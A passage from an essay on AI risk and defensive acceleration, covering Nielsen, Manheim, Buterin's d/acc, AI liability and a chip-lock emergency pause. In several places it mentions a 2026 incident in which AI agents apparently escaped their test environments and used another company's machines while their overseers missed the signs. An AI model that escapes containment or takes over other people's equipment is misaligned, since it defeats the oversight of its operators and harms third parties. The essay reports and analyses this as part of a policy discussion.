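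Nielsen also answers Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis. Any route to catastrophe that a person can describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find, so it is weak evidence of what a superintelligence might discover. A convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster, which makes the warning look wrong. And people who know of a dangerous method have good reason not to publish it. These difficulties are real, but they would make a false theory just as hard to refute, so sceptics can still fairly ask for indirect evidence, such as how quickly AI finds software flaws.

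Nielsen took the argument further in a January 2026 talk at the Astera Institute, a research organization whose motto is "The future, faster". *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), published the next month, begins with the Castle Bravo test. Nielsen now asks how vulnerable the world is at a given time, instead of whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true. In 1900 even the great powers could not have ended humanity. By 1960 the superpowers plausibly could have, at enormous expense. He thinks that in 2026 biological engineering puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups. He writes that without superintelligence he would have "considerable faith in human ingenuity to rise to the occasion".

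He thinks most technical alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their makers intend, is safety that markets already supply, because customers don't want a chatbot that insults them. In 2016 Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to deny the Holocaust, and the embarrassment encouraged later companies to train their models better. But better-behaved models also attract more customers and money, which speeds up the development of more powerful ones.

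Nielsen thinks safeguards inside a model are also easy to remove. He gives the example of Evo 2, a model trained on the genetic sequences of many organisms. Its makers left out viruses that infect animals and plants, so it is very poor at designing human viruses. But the model is public, and anyone could train it further. Companies that develop gene therapies have a legitimate reason to do so, because those therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into human cells.

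He compares trying to build a safe model to trying to make a fire-safe match. Societies protected themselves from fire with fire-resistant materials, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by redesigning matches. He puts American spending on fire safety in 2014 at more than $300 billion, though the study he cites measured the total cost of fire, including damage. Precautions made up most of that cost and came to more than 1% of national income. He has an effort of that scale in mind for AI, in the same range as the spending on AI risk that Jones's calculations support.

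The comparison with a match goes a little too far. A match works the same way in anyone's hand, but a company can watch how customers use a model on its own computers and cut them off. Open-weight models have lately trailed the best closed ones by several months, so safeguards on closed models give defenders some of the time they need. Crawford's favourite history also supports both safer products and better defences, because Underwriters' Laboratories tested toasters as well as building materials and firefighting equipment.

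Nielsen says he has no complete plan. He has considered a tax on dangerous AI, which would make companies pay for the risks they impose on others, but nobody knows what the rate should be. He points out that even for carbon dioxide, whose harm is much better understood, the Obama administration estimated the damage at about $50 a tonne, the Trump administration at under $10 and the Biden administration at over $200. He wants people to develop better ideas now because a disaster could suddenly make governments willing to use them.

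David Manheim, who proposed the fragile world hypothesis, is also concerned with time, specifically the time people need to learn to cooperate. In a 2025 essay he agreed with progress writers that societies should build more homes, power plants and transport, and that governments too often prevent it. He objected when they used the same grounds to defend the race to build more powerful AI. He argued that people learn to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly under rules that stay the same long enough to learn. If technology keeps changing the rules, they can no longer tell what they would gain by cooperating.

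Manheim used evolution as an analogy. Random mutations help a species adapt, but the best rate of mutation falls as organisms become more complex, because there is more to break. He wanted faster progress in areas such as housing and medicine, extreme caution in a few others, and a collective decision about whether to build smarter-than-human AI at all, rather than moderation in everything. He did not explain how billions of people would make such a decision.

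His distinction between building more and transforming society is clear for an apartment block and for superintelligence, but harder to apply to cases in between. In 1956 the shipping container looked like a bigger box, but it helped move whole industries across oceans. He mentions containers as a change people could absorb, which is easier to judge in hindsight.

### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, wants to speed up technology but be selective about which kinds. He named this position d/acc in *My Techno-Optimism*, published in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for "defensive", "decentralized" or "differential", according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, adds "democratic".

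The idea builds on Bostrom's principle of differential technology development, but Buterin focused almost entirely on speeding up protection rather than slowing dangerous work. He also added the condition that protection must not give more power to a central authority. A medieval castle was an excellent defence, but it made the lord who owned it harder to resist. Buterin prefers the example of Switzerland, where defence has helped to preserve democracy.

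He thinks defence and freedom depend on each other. When attacking is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a strong protector who then stays in charge. Small and democratic communities can survive without such a protector when defending is easy.

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four fields. In 2025 he added that the tools that help people survive are often closely related to those that help them thrive.

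| Field | Examples of defence | Related benefits in good times |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Solar panels and batteries that keep working when the grid fails | Cheap, clean energy |
| Biological | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make | Research on viruses that linger in the body, which might help with ageing |
| Cyber | Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else | Sharing medical data for research without loss of privacy |
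| Information | Community Notes, with which users of the social network X correct misleading posts | Similar tools that help groups find points of agreement |

To show how the fields might work together, he imagines a new virus in 2042 that, twenty years earlier, would have been five times worse than Covid-19. Wastewater monitoring has already stopped two outbreaks. This time, 60% of people wear a mask when their pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected, and the pandemic ends within two months.

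The happy ending of Buterin's invented story depends on air filters that people installed years before. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect five others, and that the 60% who follow the advice infect nobody. Without filters, each case would still lead to two more on average, and the outbreak would keep growing. If filters had already cut the five to two, the same behaviour would bring the average down to 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink.

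Others have taken up the idea. Matt Clifford, who co-led the first international AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world, according to 80,000 Hours. Entrepreneur First, which he co-founded to help people start technology businesses, launched a programme for businesses building defensive technology. A one-day event on d/acc in November 2024 covered subjects from biological defence to longevity and ended with a panel of Buterin, the economist Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado, a progress economist.

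Critics who worry about AI safety told Buterin that this would be a good plan if humanity had fifty years. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, speeding up good technologies will not be enough and governments must also slow down the bad ones. He found this the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay, and he responds to it in his later essay.

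Buterin first proposes making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. He would put the liability as close to the user as possible, but would include companies that build or sell the system, since an individual could never pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do great harm, to encourage everyone to secure their computers. Under this rule, Hugging Face, the victim in July 2026, might have had to pay if the agents had used its machines for something much worse. Many organizations have left known flaws open because a break-in would mostly hurt others, which is a reason for such a rule even if some readers find it unfair.

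If liability were not enough, Buterin would accept an emergency pause that cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Manufacturers would build a lock into industrial AI chips, and the chips would run only if three international bodies each approved them every week. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use it to favour one company. If the world's supply of AI chips doubled every year, a cut of that size would return computing power to its level of roughly three to seven years earlier. The lock would have to be in the chips before the emergency, because chips made without it would keep running.

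### Which technologies to speed up, and who decides

Crawford agrees that people can steer technology, and told Collier that they should. His practical objection in *Asterisk* was that people often cannot tell in advance which technologies will do more good than harm, or which research programmes will produce them. He praised work on specific dangers in synthetic biology, but said he heard far more praise for differential development in general than analysis of what to do in particular fields. Without that analysis, he warned, the principle easily turns into a demand to slow everything down.

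Collier gave an example of the difficulty. When Bostrom introduced the principle, he thought people might need to build AGI sooner so that it could protect them from tiny self-replicating machines. Acting on that idea would have sped up the technology that now worries Bostrom most. Collier still defended the principle, because it is mainly about what to build. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, for instance, works on germicidal light, checks for DNA orders, and systems that detect new viruses in wastewater.

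Many tools help both defenders and attackers, as the knowledge behind vaccines does. Buterin's test is whether a tool is naturally more useful for protecting than for destroying. An air filter clearly passes, but an AI system that finds software flaws doesn't, because it helps attackers too.

Using the same AI to write provably secure software does better on his test. In early 2026 an AI company announced that its agents had written a web browser with three million lines of code. Buterin replied that he would have been more impressed by 3,000 lines with a mathematical proof that no program could escape from the browser's sandbox, the sealed-off area in which it runs code from websites. Crawford quoted the remark and agreed. An attacker gains little from a proof that a sandbox is secure. A proven sandbox is also the kind of protection OpenAI needed in July, though its agents might still have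 escaped through a part the proof did not cover.

Differential development is a clear guide to specialized tools such as filters and proofs, but much less so to general-purpose AI, which can help with almost anything and is the main subject of the dispute. In 2023 Buterin responded to this problem by favoring AI that works as a tool under close human direction over AI that acts largely on its own. Since then companies have moved quickly towards agents, because customers want work done without supervising every step.

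It is also unclear who should choose. Buterin wants many funders and inventors to decide for themselves, so that no single authority can impose its mistakes on everyone. He blames central authorities for some of the harm in the pandemic, including their slowness to recognize that Covid-19 spreads through the air. But funders and inventors can also choose to build weapons, and if Nielsen is right about markets, too few investors are likely to pay for protection that benefits the whole city.

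The emergency pause is Buterin's one large exception, and Crawford had already rejected the licensing and tracking of chips that such a plan might need. The pause would also create a single point of failure, because any one of the three bodies could stop every locked chip in the world by refusing its weekly approval or by losing its computers to a hacker for eight days. If hospitals and power companies depended on those chips, they would all lose them at the same time.

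The three bodies would also have to recognize the emergency. Buterin would use the pause if AI close to superintelligence gave warning signs of catastrophic damage. For weeks in 2026, OpenAI missed signs that its own agents were leaving their test environments, even though it could read their messages.
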